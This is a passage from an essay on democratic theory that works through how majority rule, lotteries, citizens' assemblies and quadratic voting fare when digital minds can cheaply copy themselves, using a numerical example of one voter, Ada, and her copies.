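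Still, equal moral status cannot be enough for a vote, since children and foreign visitors have it and do not vote. Li (2022), in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, discusses three philosophers who deny that equal standing by itself justifies equal votes. Ronald Dworkin and David Estlund defend equal votes on other grounds. Steven Wall thinks equal standing is compatible with John Stuart Mill's plural voting, which gives everyone a vote and some people several. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly hold that artificial persons would have the same standing as humans, but that justice might require giving them different rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also separates protection from power. It makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some other rights could help them take over.

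The third claim, that copying should not win votes, follows from the reasons majorities tend to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* sets out Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when a question has a correct answer and voters vote sincerely, independently of one another, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If a hundred such voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If Ada, one of the hundred, then makes 99 copies of herself, she and her copies cast 100 of the 199 votes. If the copies always agree with her, the majority is right only when Ada is, which is 60% of the time. Lebrun's *The Artificial Voter* considers whether AI systems might meet the usual grounds for voting rights better than humans do, for example by processing more information. Even if a system's judgement earned it a vote, a hundred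 copies of that judgement would still add only one independent opinion.

Each family of mechanisms handles the conflict differently.

| Mechanism | Equal vote or chance for every living being? | Does Ada gain by copying herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | yes | yes |
| Random ballot | yes | yes, from a 40% to a 70% chance |
| Quadratic voting, equal credits for each being | yes | yes, each copy brings more credits |
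| Votes weighted by interests | no | yes, if each copy has interests of her own |
| Fixed share for each lineage | no | no |
| Fixed seats for constituencies | not in general | only within her constituency's seats |
| One vote each, with limits on copying | yes | only up to the legal limit |

A "yes" in the middle column means that the country has kept equal votes but let copying bring some political advantage. A country with fixed shares has given up equal votes among the living, unless it declares that all the Adas are one person. In that case, it has given up the separate standing of copies. A country that limits copying can keep all three claims if the limit is strict enough, but it restricts the freedom to reproduce. Those who think a majority of copies should prevail keep the first two claims and drop the third.

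### Why equals should have equal votes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer defends equal votes as a fair compromise. When people disagree about how to run what they share, he argues, each in effect claims to be dictator, and an equal say is fair because everyone gives up the same amount of that claim. Jeremy Waldron similarly sees an equal say as a way of respecting each person's point of view.

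Agreement among a hundred fresh copies of Ada can't by itself be a reason to merge their votes. Two neighbours who agree about everything still have two votes, because each could change her mind. A better reason to merge the copies' votes is that Ada chose to create them knowing that they would agree, so she has given up much less of her claim to rule than her neighbours have.

Thomas Christiano bases democracy on *public equality*, which requires a society to treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011), he argues that people who disagree about justice can meet this requirement by giving everyone an equal say in making laws, within limits set by basic liberties and an economic minimum. His argument counts strongly against excluding anyone whom society recognises as a member. He thinks that barring even one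 blameless citizen from an election or two violates public equality clearly enough to justify overturning a democratic decision.

People must be able to count the voters to see that votes are equal. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" presupposes persons who are separate and easy to count, and they doubt that a system able to copy itself and merge again contains a definite number of persons. Suppose Ada is such a system, and her neighbours cannot tell whether she is one person or a hundred. They won't see the vote as equal if Ada and her copies get a hundred votes, but neither will Ada and her copies if they have to share one.

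Christiano also says that democracy is particularly suitable where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, because nearly all of their basic interests depend on one another. He treats this as a sufficient condition for democracy to be just, so unequal stakes don't rule out equal votes. But stakes may well be unequal between humans, who need clean water, and minds that need electricity. Unequal stakes are one reason some theorists prefer to give people power in proportion to their stakes.

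Niko Kolodny argues that unequal opportunity to influence political decisions creates social hierarchy, because those decisions direct the use of force, and power over force usually determines who gets other kinds of power. On this view, a state creates a lower caste if it denies copies the vote, but if it gives every copy a vote, it places people who can afford copies above those who can't. If each of the hundred originals had made 99 copies, the vote would have been 4,000 to 6,000, and the proposal would have failed by the same proportion as before. Kolodny's argument therefore applies to Ada's unequal opportunity to copy herself as much as to her copies' votes.

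In *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, Bengtson argues against Kolodny that people can relate as equals even when their votes have different weights, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just. This seems most plausible when the reason for a smaller vote doesn't imply that the voter is worth less. By that standard, the fact that there are a hundred copies of someone is a better reason for making them share a vote than the fact that they were manufactured.

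### May's theorem

May's theorem, which singles out majority rule, also serves as a mathematical argument for equal votes. It concerns a fixed group choosing between two options, *x* and *y*, where each voter supports one or abstains. May imposed four conditions on the rule:

- *Decisiveness*: every possible set of ballots produces exactly one result, which is *x*, *y* or a tie.
- *Anonymity*: exchanging ballots between voters doesn't change the result.
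- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches sides, so does the result.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if *x* is winning or tied, and some voters move towards *x* while none moves away, *x* wins.

Simple majority rule meets all four, and May proved that no other rule does. Anonymity means that only the numbers on each side matter. If the numbers are equal and everyone switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to switch with the votes, so it can only be a tie. If *x* has more supporters than *y*, there would be a tie if the surplus supporters abstained. Positive responsiveness makes *x* the winner once the first of them returns to *x*, and *x* still wins when the others return.

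The theorem does not settle whether Ada's copies should vote. May compared different ballots from the same voters and did not consider what should happen when somebody adds voters. Majority rule among 199 beings meets his conditions, and so does majority rule among 100 lineages with one ballot each. The lineage rule is anonymous if the voters are lineages, but not if they are individuals. Once a country has decided who the voters are, the theorem is a strong argument for majority rule between two options.

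### Who has a claim to a vote

Democratic theorists mostly use one of two principles to decide who should have a say. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. Under the *all-subjected principle*, everyone whom the decision coerces or places under a duty should have one. The principles differ when a factory pollutes a river that flows into another country. The people downstream suffer the effects, but the factory's government has no authority over them.

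A digital mind could qualify under both principles. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an AI with a psychology like an adult human's. She is subject to laws and social rules but cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord. Her maker also stops her from expressing political views because it fears annoying customers. If someone copied Emma a hundred times, each copy would be subject to the same rules, and a law allowing her maker to delete copies would threaten each of them separately, so neither principle gives any reason to count the hundred copies as one.

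Both principles also leave open how large a say each person should have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having a say could mean having a vote or merely being able to negotiate. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle allows, forbids or requires votes of different weights.

Taken literally, the two principles would give the vote to too many entities. Pollution affects rivers, and some legal systems have made rivers legal persons, but nobody proposes letting them vote. A voter also needs *political patiency*, meaning interests that deserve political concern for the voter's own sake, and *political agency*, the capacity to form political judgements and act on them.

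Standards for patiency can be more or less demanding. On the least demanding, anything organised towards a goal has interests, but this would include viruses and much existing software. A narrower standard requires the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. A stricter one requires the ability to form and pursue a plan for one's life, but then the interests of small children would deserve no political concern at all, which is hard to accept. The standard based on feeling avoids that problem, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would object that it excludes a person who has the two moral powers but no experiences.

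Agency matters particularly for the all-subjected principle, because a law can place duties only on someone able to follow it. A stronger version also requires that the voter be able to recognise the law's authority, for example by obeying a speed limit because it is the law and not only to avoid a fine. A mind that can suffer but cannot make such judgements needs protection and perhaps a representative. Minds with no interests of their own might be useful advisers if they judge well.

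These conditions restrict which kinds of minds qualify but don't limit how many there may be of each. If Ada qualifies, so do her copies. A mind designed never to change its opinion about the river might not, since Howells-Whitaker and Lazar connect personhood with the ability to revise one's conception of the good. But they also think that testing a prospective citizen's capacities before letting her vote would insult her, even if almost everyone passed. They think someone who behaves in every way like a competent citizen should be presumed an equal. A state that accepts this can't easily screen out voters whom a company has designed to be stubborn.

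The state also cannot settle whether to enrol the copies by a vote, because the result can depend on whether the copies take part. Suppose Ada's side wants to enrol them and the other side does not. The motion fails by 40 to 60 if only the originals vote, and passes by 139 to 60 if the copies vote too.

### Equality among beings or among lineages

Viehoff's *Power and Equality* describes political equality as a matter of how political power is distributed among the members of a particular group. In Ada's country, that group could be everyone now alive or the hundred lineages. The Adas hold 100 of 199 votes if each living being has one, but one of 100 if each lineage has one, which gives each Ada a hundredth of a vote.

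Equality among lineages preserves everyone's original share of the vote, since Ada can't enlarge hers at her neighbours' expense by copying herself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, for example over intellectual property or a shared reputation. They could hold a vote collectively too. But people don't accept this arrangement among humans. Eight adult siblings don't share their parents' two votes, because each has her own life and opinions. The longer the Adas live apart, the more they resemble those siblings, and the less fair it is for them to share one vote while a neighbour who has no copies keeps a whole one.

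A lottery also raises the question of whether equality concerns people's chances before the draw or their power after it. If the country draws one decision-maker from all 199 beings, each has about a 0.5% chance of being chosen, but afterwards one has all the power and 198 have none. That may satisfy someone who wants a fair compromise between competing claims to rule, but someone who shares Kolodny's worry about hierarchy will want to know how long the winner holds office and what she can do in it.

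A lottery also leaves open whether to count living beings or lineages. Drawing from all living beings gives each being an equal chance, and gives the Adas together just over 50%. Drawing a lineage first and then one of its members gives each lineage an equal chance. The Adas then have 1% together and 0.01% each, while each of their neighbours has 1%.

### Limiting the votes of illegal copies

The two non-discrimination principles do not commit Bostrom and Shulman to equal votes for all copies. They hold that beings of equal moral status may deserve different treatment. For example, a doctor may give a scarce treatment to the patient who will benefit more, and a parent may favour her own child. They also allow for overriding practical reasons, and give the example of limiting the political power of illegal copies to deter people from making them and to contain the damage if somebody does.

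Burdening an illegal copy to discourage somebody else's crime is harder to defend than the other two cases, in which the doctor and the parent respond to a need or a relationship. Many legal systems once restricted inheritance by children born outside marriage, partly to discourage parents from having them. Most reformers came to think this unjust, because the children had done nothing wrong. Christiano's remark about the blameless citizen supports the same conclusion.

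There are two decent replies. First, a vote is power over other people, whereas an inheritance mainly benefits the heir, so Ada's neighbours have a complaint if she gains that power by breaking the law. Second, the copies may share some of the responsibility. Bostrom and Shulman compare related instances of an AI to earlier and later stages of one human life, and we hold people responsible for what they did last year. A copy who remembers deciding to break the law is connected to that decision much as Ada is. This second reply doesn't apply to copies that a thief made of an unwilling original, or to minds that a company designed from scratch.

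Even where both replies work, they justify only enough restriction to remove Ada's gain. If the lineage shares one vote, she gains nothing, so the state need not exclude her copies altogether. Protection from deletion, the right to own property and access to the courts don't directly win her votes, so deterrence is no reason to withhold them. The argument also weakens as the copies diverge from her. If the state restores their votes after a year, a patient maker can wait, but once the copies no longer reliably vote her way, their votes no longer reward her for making them.

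Bostrom and Shulman's claim is therefore strongest when copies of a willing maker temporarily share a vote. It gives much less support to a permanent class of people without votes, and they themselves say that the main purpose of their two principles is to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused caste. The legislature would also need scrutiny, since a governing party could outlaw only the kinds of copying its opponents use.

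### The weight ratio

The *weight ratio* measures how far a rule departs from equal votes. It is the largest voting weight or chance of selection that any being holds, divided by the smallest:

*R = w*(largest) / *w*(smallest).

Under one person, one vote, *R* is 1. If some beings have no vote while others do, *R* is infinite.

The measure can also cover representation. The *Report on Dual Voting For Persons Belonging to National Minorities* quotes a European code of electoral practice that distinguishes equal voting rights, where each voter has the same number of votes, from equal voting power, where seats are distributed evenly between constituencies. If one district has a seat for every 50,000 people and another has one for every 100,000, *R* for representation is 2 even if each person has one vote.

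For copies, the ratio shows how much equality a country has to give up to contain a large lineage. Suppose a lineage of *m* members shares a combined weight of *W* votes equally, *W* is no larger than *m*, and everyone outside it has one vote. Each member then has *W/m* of a vote, so

*R = m/W*, or *W × R = m*.

With *m* fixed, the state can reduce the lineage's combined weight only by raising the ratio in the same proportion. Ada's lineage of 100 would have 100 votes at a ratio of 1, 10 votes at 10, and one vote at 100. Her side has 39 other supporters and faces 60 opponents, so it wins if her lineage has more than 21 votes. To stop her copies from changing the result, the state has to accept a ratio of at least 100/21, or about 4.8. For a lineage of 10,000, the minimum would be about 476.

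The ratio of the largest voting weight to the smallest is the same whether one person has half a vote or half the population does, so it doesn't show how many people are affected. It also measures weight, which can differ greatly from power. Suppose three blocs hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two blocs can pass it, so all three have equal power, although each of the larger blocs has 24.5 times the weight of the smallest.

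A rule can also have a perfect ratio because nobody's vote does much. The unanimity-or-coin rule, for example, scores 1.

The ratio also doesn't detect permanent minorities, groups that lose repeatedly because the same majority always votes together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as a serious problem for theories of public equality. Ada and her 99 copies cast 100 of the country's 199 votes. The ratio is 1, but the other 99 people lose whenever the Adas all vote against them.

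## Choosing decision-makers by lot

If Ada's country decided by lot, her 99 neighbours would win some of the votes in which she and her copies all oppose them.

Sortition, or choosing decision-makers by lot from the population, was common in some states before elections became common. Athens filled its Council of 500 and its magistracies this way from 462 to 322 BC, and Florence drew its government and legislative council by lot from 1328 to 1530 (Procaccia, *Sortition*, 2025). Governments have recently revived the practice in *citizens' assemblies*, where a random sample of residents studies an issue and proposes a policy. An assembly in Ireland led to the referendum that legalised abortion, according to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024).

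A lottery can pick people or a ballot. *Combining Lotteries and Voting* (Saunders 2011) compares a proposal of each kind. Under the first, only a random sample of citizens deliberates and votes, largely to save money. Under the second, Saunders's own, everyone votes and officials draw a single ballot, which determines the decision. He calls this *lottery voting*, and it is the same rule as *random ballot*.

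### The case for a random assembly

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would abolish elections. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* describes the plan in his book of the same name to give American federal lawmaking to 20 single-issue legislatures, each made up of 450 randomly selected adults serving three-year terms. Members would choose among proposals from advocacy and citizens' groups, spend a long period learning from experts and affected people, and then debate and vote.

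Guerrero mainly argues that voters know too little about policy to tell whether their representatives are solving problems, so elections put little pressure on representatives to solve them, and rich interests can capture those representatives. Members drawn by lot have no campaigns to fund, and they have time to learn. The reviewer doubts that selection by lot would keep money out, because an industry could still influence the experts or flood the agenda with its own proposals.

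The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks representative democracy keeps ordinary citizens at a distance from power, and she favours forms of representation that don't depend on elections. The Nation's *Can “Lottocracy” Save Democracy From Itself?* reports that she expects randomly selected representatives to be harder to buy and more varied in their politics, ethnicity, gender and wealth.

Copying threatens both advantages. If Ada's country drew a panel of 25 from all 199 beings, Adas would hold 12.6 seats on average and a majority about half the time. A rich interest could pay for copies before the draw instead of bribing panel members.

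Copies could also influence an assembly without sitting in it. Guerrero suggests using signatures to help decide which advocates the members hear. According to an article on Resilience, Landemore's system lets citizens who gather enough signatures put an item on the agenda. A lineage of a million could collect a million signatures in an afternoon, so protecting only the draw would leave petitions open to influence by copies.

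### The case for drawing one ballot

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that the three ideas in his title are separable. He defines democracy as making decisions that respond to what members want, and political equality as giving each member an equal chance of influence. Random ballot meets both definitions without majority rule, because every voter has the same chance of deciding the matter and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

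His case for random ballot depends on permanent minorities. He imagines a society in which three quarters of the people care only about saving money and one quarter will pay for beauty. If they face four decisions about street cleaning and tree planting, majority rule would give all four to the savers. Tossing a coin each time would give the minority two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Random ballot would give the minority one on average.

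Saunders thinks majority rule may well be better than random ballot where majorities shift from issue to issue, because a lottery often satisfies fewer people. In Ada's original vote, random ballot would have a 40% chance of overruling 60 people in favour of 40. But her copies form the kind of permanent bloc that worries him. If all 100 Adas voted one way and the other 99 people voted the other way, the 99 would have a 49.7% chance of winning under random ballot and none under majority rule.

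### Why random ballot gives no reason to lie

Suppose voters must choose between cleaning the river, building a school and laying a tram line. Officials draw one ballot at random, and its top choice wins. Ada likes the river best. Her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then her top choice wins, so she never has a reason to put anything above the river. In an ordinary election, she might vote for her second choice instead because it had a better chance of winning.

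Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, identifies all the rules with this property. He considers rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter, with no ties, and give every option a probability of winning. Such a rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules of two simple types:

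- *Unilateral* rules ignore every ballot except that of one particular voter.
- *Duple* rules can only ever choose one of two particular options.

Random ballot is a lottery over unilateral rules, in which only one voter's ballot affects the outcome. Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules, in which only two options can win.

A further requirement is that an option never win if everyone prefers some other option to it. The majority vote between two random options fails this requirement because everyone may prefer a third option to both. Gibbard shows that when there are at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules that meet it pick a voter at random and choose that voter's favourite. Each voter's chance of being picked must be fixed, but some voters may have a bigger chance than others.

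Gibbard considered random ballot unattractive and called lotteries of this general kind "grossly defective". One defect is that they can fail to select a good compromise. Suppose half the voters value the river at 1 and the tram at 0, the other half value them the other way round, and everyone values the school at 0.9. Random ballot picks the river or the tram, so each voter's expected value is 0.5. Every voter would be better off with the school, but it cannot win because nobody ranks it first. Gibbard proves that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule can avoid all losses of this sort only by making one voter a permanent dictator.

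Honesty is also harder to guarantee when voters like two options equally. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random ballot to such voters is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness.

Gibbard's theorem assumes a fixed number of voters. Under random ballot, a voter has no reason to misreport her views, but she may still have a reason to create more people who share them.

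### What copies do to a lottery

With *S* supporters, *O* opponents and *k* copies of a supporter, a proposal's chance under random ballot is

*(S + k) / (S + O + k)*.

Ada's 99 copies raise the proposal's chance from 40% to 139/199, or 69.8%. Under this rule an extra vote always helps, which Saunders considers a virtue because even a side with a safe majority has a reason to persuade more people. It also gives every side a reason to make more copies. Persuading one opponent would raise the proposal's chance from 40% to 41%, while making one copy would raise it to 40.6%, but copying is likely to be easier.

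A panel that decides by majority responds much more sharply. Suppose officials draw 25 members from *n* beings, of whom *s* support the proposal, and members vote as they would have voted at the polls. The chance that supporters have at least 13 seats is

*the sum, for x from 13 to 25, of C(s, x) × C(n − s, 25 − x) / C(n, 25)*,

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. This gives 12.0% before Ada makes any copies and 98.8% after she makes 99. Here are the results for different numbers of copies, including lotteries that draw a lineage first and then one of its members.

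| Rule | No copies, 40 to 60 | 20 copies, 60 to 60 | 21 copies, 61 to 60 | 99 copies, 139 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | fails | tie | passes | passes |
| Random ballot | 40% | 50% | 50.4% | 69.8% |
| Panel of 25 | 12.0% | 50% | 51.9% | 98.8% |
| Random ballot, lineage first | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Panel of 25, lineages first | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Under random ballot, the twenty-first copy, which wins the vote under simple majority, raises Ada's chance of winning by less than half a percentage point, and no single copy guarantees a win. Each copy adds less than the one before, so whether copying is worthwhile depends on the price of a copy. If winning is again worth 50,000 dollars to Ada herself and a copy costs 1,000 dollars, she would make none, because even the first would improve her chances by an amount worth only 297 dollars.

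At ten dollars a copy, random ballot no longer deters her. She would buy 448 copies for 4,480 dollars, giving her side an 89% chance of winning. If both sides can buy copies for almost nothing, each side's chance approaches its share of the spending. A side that outspends its opponents two to one wins about two thirds of the time, whereas it would win every time under majority rule.

Larger panels bring back the majority threshold. Suppose copying raises support for a proposal from 48% to 52% in a country of many millions. The proposal's chance of passing also rises by four points under random ballot, but it rises from about 42% to 58% with a panel of 25, and from under 20% to nearly 80% with one of Guerrero's 450-member legislatures. A larger assembly is a better sample of the population, but it also increases the advantage gained by copying past the halfway mark.

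Amar (1984) proposes electing a legislature by random ballot to give fairer representation to groups such as libertarians and socialists, whom courts rarely recognise as minorities in need of protection. But if the members then decide by majority, a faction that copies itself until it makes up just over half the electorate will probably control the chamber if it has many seats.

### Drawing a lineage first

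The state could remove the gain from copying by drawing a lineage first and then one of its members. Under a random ballot, Ada's lineage would then have a 1% chance of deciding the vote, whatever its size. As long as its members agree, copying leaves the proposal's chance of passing at 40% under a random ballot, or at 12.0% with a panel drawn from 25 different lineages, so both rules are copy-resistant.

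They also still give voters no reason to misreport their preferences, because Gibbard's theorem allows voters to have unequal chances. The Adas split their lineage's 1%, so each neighbour has 100 times the weight of each Ada. The ratio is the same for the panel, where each neighbour has a 25% chance of a seat and each Ada has a 0.25% chance.

A lottery handles disagreement within a lineage well. Suppose 30 of the Adas come to oppose the proposal. Its chance under random ballot is now 39.7%, because the lineage's 1% splits 70 to 30. The dissenters keep their share of influence without the Adas having to agree on a common position. If the lineage instead cast one vote by internal majority, the dissenters would have no influence.

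A compromise would be to draw each lineage with probability proportional to the square root of its size. This would give the proposal a 45% chance and reduce the weight ratio to 10.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies already commonly draw in two stages, choosing cities first and then residents. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies the first stage, using data from a German assembly on nutrition. If organisers choose cities in proportion to population and then invite the same number of people from each, every resident has an equal chance of an invitation. If they instead give every city the same chance, people in small towns are more likely to be invited than people in large cities. A lineage-first lottery deliberately gives every lineage the same chance, so each Ada, like a resident of the largest city, is less likely to be chosen than a member of a smaller group.

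### Quotas and false claims of lineage

Real assemblies are rarely simple random samples. Organisers invite people at random, but many refuse, and those who accept may differ from the public. Organisers therefore set quotas to keep the panel close to the population in traits such as age, sex and region.

Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. Suppose half a country's people live in rural areas but only 10 of 100 volunteers do, and the organisers want a panel of 20 with 10 rural members. Every rural volunteer is certain of a seat, while each of the 90 others has an 11% chance. An urban volunteer who passed as rural would raise her chance to 91%, since 11 people would compete for the 10 rural seats.

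Most assemblies have several overlapping quotas, so many panels satisfy them and the organisers have some control over each volunteer's chance of selection. An algorithm that Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021 looks for a lottery over these panels that makes those chances as equal as possible. One version, Leximin, maximises the lowest chance, then the next lowest, and so on. The German nutrition assembly used the researchers' method.

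Flanigan and other researchers later found that volunteers could guarantee themselves a seat under Leximin by misreporting their characteristics. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that the algorithm raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, so someone who claims a rare combination of traits can be certain of selection. An alternative called Goldilocks tries to avoid chances that are too high or too low. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes instead giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Drawing panels at random until one met the quotas would achieve this but take far too long, so the paper provides a faster algorithm.

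Adding a quota of one seat per lineage would not make the draw copy-resistant. Suppose all 199 beings, including the 100 Adas, volunteer for the panel of 25. Leximin would always seat an Ada, because that is the only way to give each Ada a 1% chance, the highest possible under the quota. By copying herself, Ada would have raised her lineage's chance of a seat from 25% to 100%.

Giving every permitted panel an equal chance of being drawn has nearly the same effect as Leximin. For every three permitted panels without an Ada, there are 100 with one, so her lineage gets a seat 97% of the time. The proposal's chance of a majority rises from 12.0% to 16.3% under Leximin and to 16.1% under the equal draw. Both methods treat the hundred Adas as a hundred volunteers, each with her own claim to a seat. To stop copies from adding influence, the organisers would have to draw one Ada at random to represent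 her lineage in the pool before drawing the panel.

Any lineage rule also gives copies a reason to lie about their origin. With a random ballot that draws lineages first, an Ada who passed as an unrelated newcomer would raise her own chance from one in 10,000 to one in 101. Her chance would be 99 times as high, which is almost the same as the weight ratio. A better selection algorithm cannot remove this incentive, because it follows from giving lineages equal chances. If all 99 copies passed as newcomers, the proposal would be back at 69.8%, so the rule needs a reliable record of who descends from whom.

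### Equal chances and unequal power

When an assembly chosen by lot replaces elections, people who aren't selected lose their vote. A reviewer in Boston Review calculates that under Guerrero's plan, about 99.997% of Americans would have no direct influence over federal policy at any given time. In an election, they can at least choose which party's programme becomes law.

According to another review of the book, Greene's *Lottocracy* (2026), Guerrero replies that each citizen would have about a 12% chance of serving at some point in life, which he thinks is worth more than a tiny chance of swinging an election. That figure presumably includes many bodies besides the 20 federal legislatures, which would take in only 3,000 new members a year, or 180,000 over 60 years, less than 0.1% of American adults. The reply is weak for copies under a lineage-first lottery, because if a lineage of 100 shared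 a 12% chance, each member would have about a 0.12% chance.

Random ballot answers the objection better, since everybody still votes and any ballot may decide the result. Each voter's chance is tiny in a large country, but she doesn't have to wait years to be eligible.

Another complaint about assemblies is that they are only weakly accountable. Zakaras (2010), in *Lot and Democratic Representation*, points out that elected governments are at least minimally responsive to the public because voters can remove the elites who govern them. Members chosen by lot don't face re-election. Guerrero distinguishes the political accountability that elections provide from moral accountability. He thinks moral accountability matters more, and that randomly chosen members can have just as much of it. Greene answers that political accountability often encourages the moral kind. She also worries that mass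 movements for reform would have no organisation through which to gain power.

Cheap copying weakens this objection, because an elected government is accountable to whoever forms the electorate. A representative who needs a majority of the 199 must please the Adas, and can ignore the other 99 people if the Adas stay loyal. If a company paid for the copies, the representative would be accountable to voters the company had selected. A lineage-first lottery at least keeps Ada or the company from gaining seats by making more copies.

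People with an equal chance of being selected may not be equally able to serve. The Boston Review critic observes that someone living on a trust fund can accept a three-year term more easily than someone caring for a sick grandparent. Guerrero would protect members' jobs and pay them at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if that is higher than $100,000. These measures would reduce the financial burden of serving, but they would not help a caregiver whose grandparent cannot move.

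Digital minds might also find it easier to accept a seat, since an Ada who wins one could leave another copy to do her job and look after her friends. If every Ada accepted a place and half of her neighbours refused, a panel drawn from all 199 beings would be about two-thirds Ada.

The same critic asks why a lottocracy shouldn't draw people at age 18 and let them rule for life. Everyone would start with an equal chance, but after the draw nearly all citizens would know that they would never hold power. That is a good reason to limit what the winners can do and for how long, as Guerrero's single-issue legislatures and three-year terms would. Random ballot limits the winner further, because the voter whose ballot is drawn decides one question and holds no office. If the ballot is secret, nobody needs to know who she was.

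But random ballot can also enact what almost everyone opposes. A proposal with one supporter among 100 voters has a 1% chance, even if it would strip copies of all legal protection. Saunders answers that courts should strike down unjust laws however many people support them. He would also consider excluding any option with less than about 10% of the vote, but opponents could then eliminate a proposal by making enough copies to push its share below the cutoff. With a 10% cutoff, if Ada's opponents made 300 copies, her 40 votes would be a tenth of the total and her proposal would have a 10% chance. If they made 301, her share would fall just below the cutoff and her proposal would have no chance.

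Losers also have a reason to try again. If Ada's side could bring back its proposal after each defeat, it would have a 78% chance of winning at least once in three votes without making any copies. Saunders suggests protecting each decision from a new vote for a period that voters choose along with the policy. Voters would have to weigh the benefit of protecting a victory against the risk of being stuck with a defeat.

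## Quadratic voting

Majority rule and random ballot give every voter an equal say on a question, however much it affects them. Quadratic voting lets people cast more votes on the questions they care about most. Casting *v* votes on a question costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The second vote adds 3 credits to the total, and the tenth adds 19.

Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proposed the rule to protect minorities with strong views from majorities with weak ones. In their original version, the credits are money, which voters can use to buy votes for or against a proposal. The organisers divide each voter's payment equally among all the others.

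### Why the price is a square

Suppose Ada would gain *u* dollars if the proposal passed, and an extra vote has a probability *q* of changing the result. The extra vote is then worth *qu* to her. If *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, the price of a little more influence is 2*v* dollars per vote, because that is the rate at which *v*² rises. She keeps buying until the price equals the benefit:

*2v = qu*, so *v = qu/2*.

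If *q* is the same for everyone, a voter who cares three times as much as her neighbour casts three times as many votes. Opponents have a negative *u* and buy votes against the proposal. The final total is *q*/2 times the sum of everybody's gains and losses, so the proposal passes when its supporters' total gains exceed its opponents' total losses.

Other prices don't have this property. If *v* votes cost *v* to the power *r*, then by the same calculation votes are proportional to *u* to the power 1/(*r* − 1). With a cubic price, someone who cares four times as much casts only twice as many votes. As *r* falls towards 1, the voter who cares most outvotes everyone else, and as *r* grows, all voters cast closer to the same number. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Lalley and Weyl's proof that, if voters agree on *q*, only a quadratic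 price can guarantee the choice with the greatest total benefit.

In reality, *q* depends on how many votes everyone else buys. In *Nash Equilbria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), Lalley and Weyl model voters who take this into account. They prove that as the population grows, votes become approximately proportional to values and the expected loss from wrong decisions becomes negligible relative to the stakes.

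The result assumes that voters' values are independent draws from the same distribution, that each voter buys votes for her own benefit without making deals, and that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Above all, it assumes that each voter has a single identity. Lalley and Weyl cautioned against high-stakes uses where no central body verifies voters' identities.

### Money and voice credits

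The assumption about dollars is false in any unequal society. Suppose two people would benefit equally from a clean river, but one is so rich that a dollar matters to her only a hundredth as much. By the formula above, she would buy a hundred times as many votes, spending 10,000 times as much as her poorer neighbour, if she could afford it. If both instead spent the same share of their wealth, the square root would reduce her advantage, since a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes.

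Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed giving everyone the same budget of *voice credits*, which voters can spend only on votes and must spread over several referendums. Georgescu and colleagues extend this to elections with more than two options and consider it the most practical version of quadratic voting.

With equal budgets, votes measure how much a voter cares about one issue relative to the others on the ballot. Suppose each of the hundred originals has 100 credits to divide between the river and a tram line. The 40 supporters of the river proposal put all their credits into it and cast 10 votes each. The 60 opponents care more about the tram, so they spend 64 credits there and 36 on the river, which buys 6 votes each. The river proposal passes by 400 votes to 360, although most voters oppose it. The credits show that the river matters more to its supporters than the tram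 does, but they can't show whether a supporter cares about the river more than an opponent does, because a voter who cares intensely about everything gets the same budget as one who hardly cares about anything.

If the river is the only question, nobody has another use for credits. Everyone spends all 100 and casts 10 votes, and the proposal fails by 400 to 600. Quadratic voting then gives the same result as a simple majority vote.

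### Ada's credits

Suppose the river proposal is the only one on the ballot and Ada makes 99 copies of herself. If the state gives each copy 100 new credits, each casts 10 votes and the proposal passes by 1,390 to 600. She needs only 21 copies to win, the same number as under simple majority.

Fresh credits also let Ada avoid the rising number of credits needed for each extra vote. Someone who has cast 10 votes needs 300 more credits to reach 20, but Ada can get each additional ten votes by making another copy for 1,000 dollars, without limit.

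The state might instead make the Adas share the original 100 credits. If *n* identities split *w* credits equally, each has *w/n* and casts the square root of that many votes. Together they cast

*n × √(w/n) = √(nw)*.

Dividing the credits among *n* identities therefore multiplies the votes by √*n*. A hundred Adas with one credit each cast 100 votes, whereas the original alone had 10. The other 39 supporters cast 390 votes, so the proposal fails by 490 to 600. Ada needs 441 copies to win, the same number she would need if each lineage's weight were the square root of its membership.

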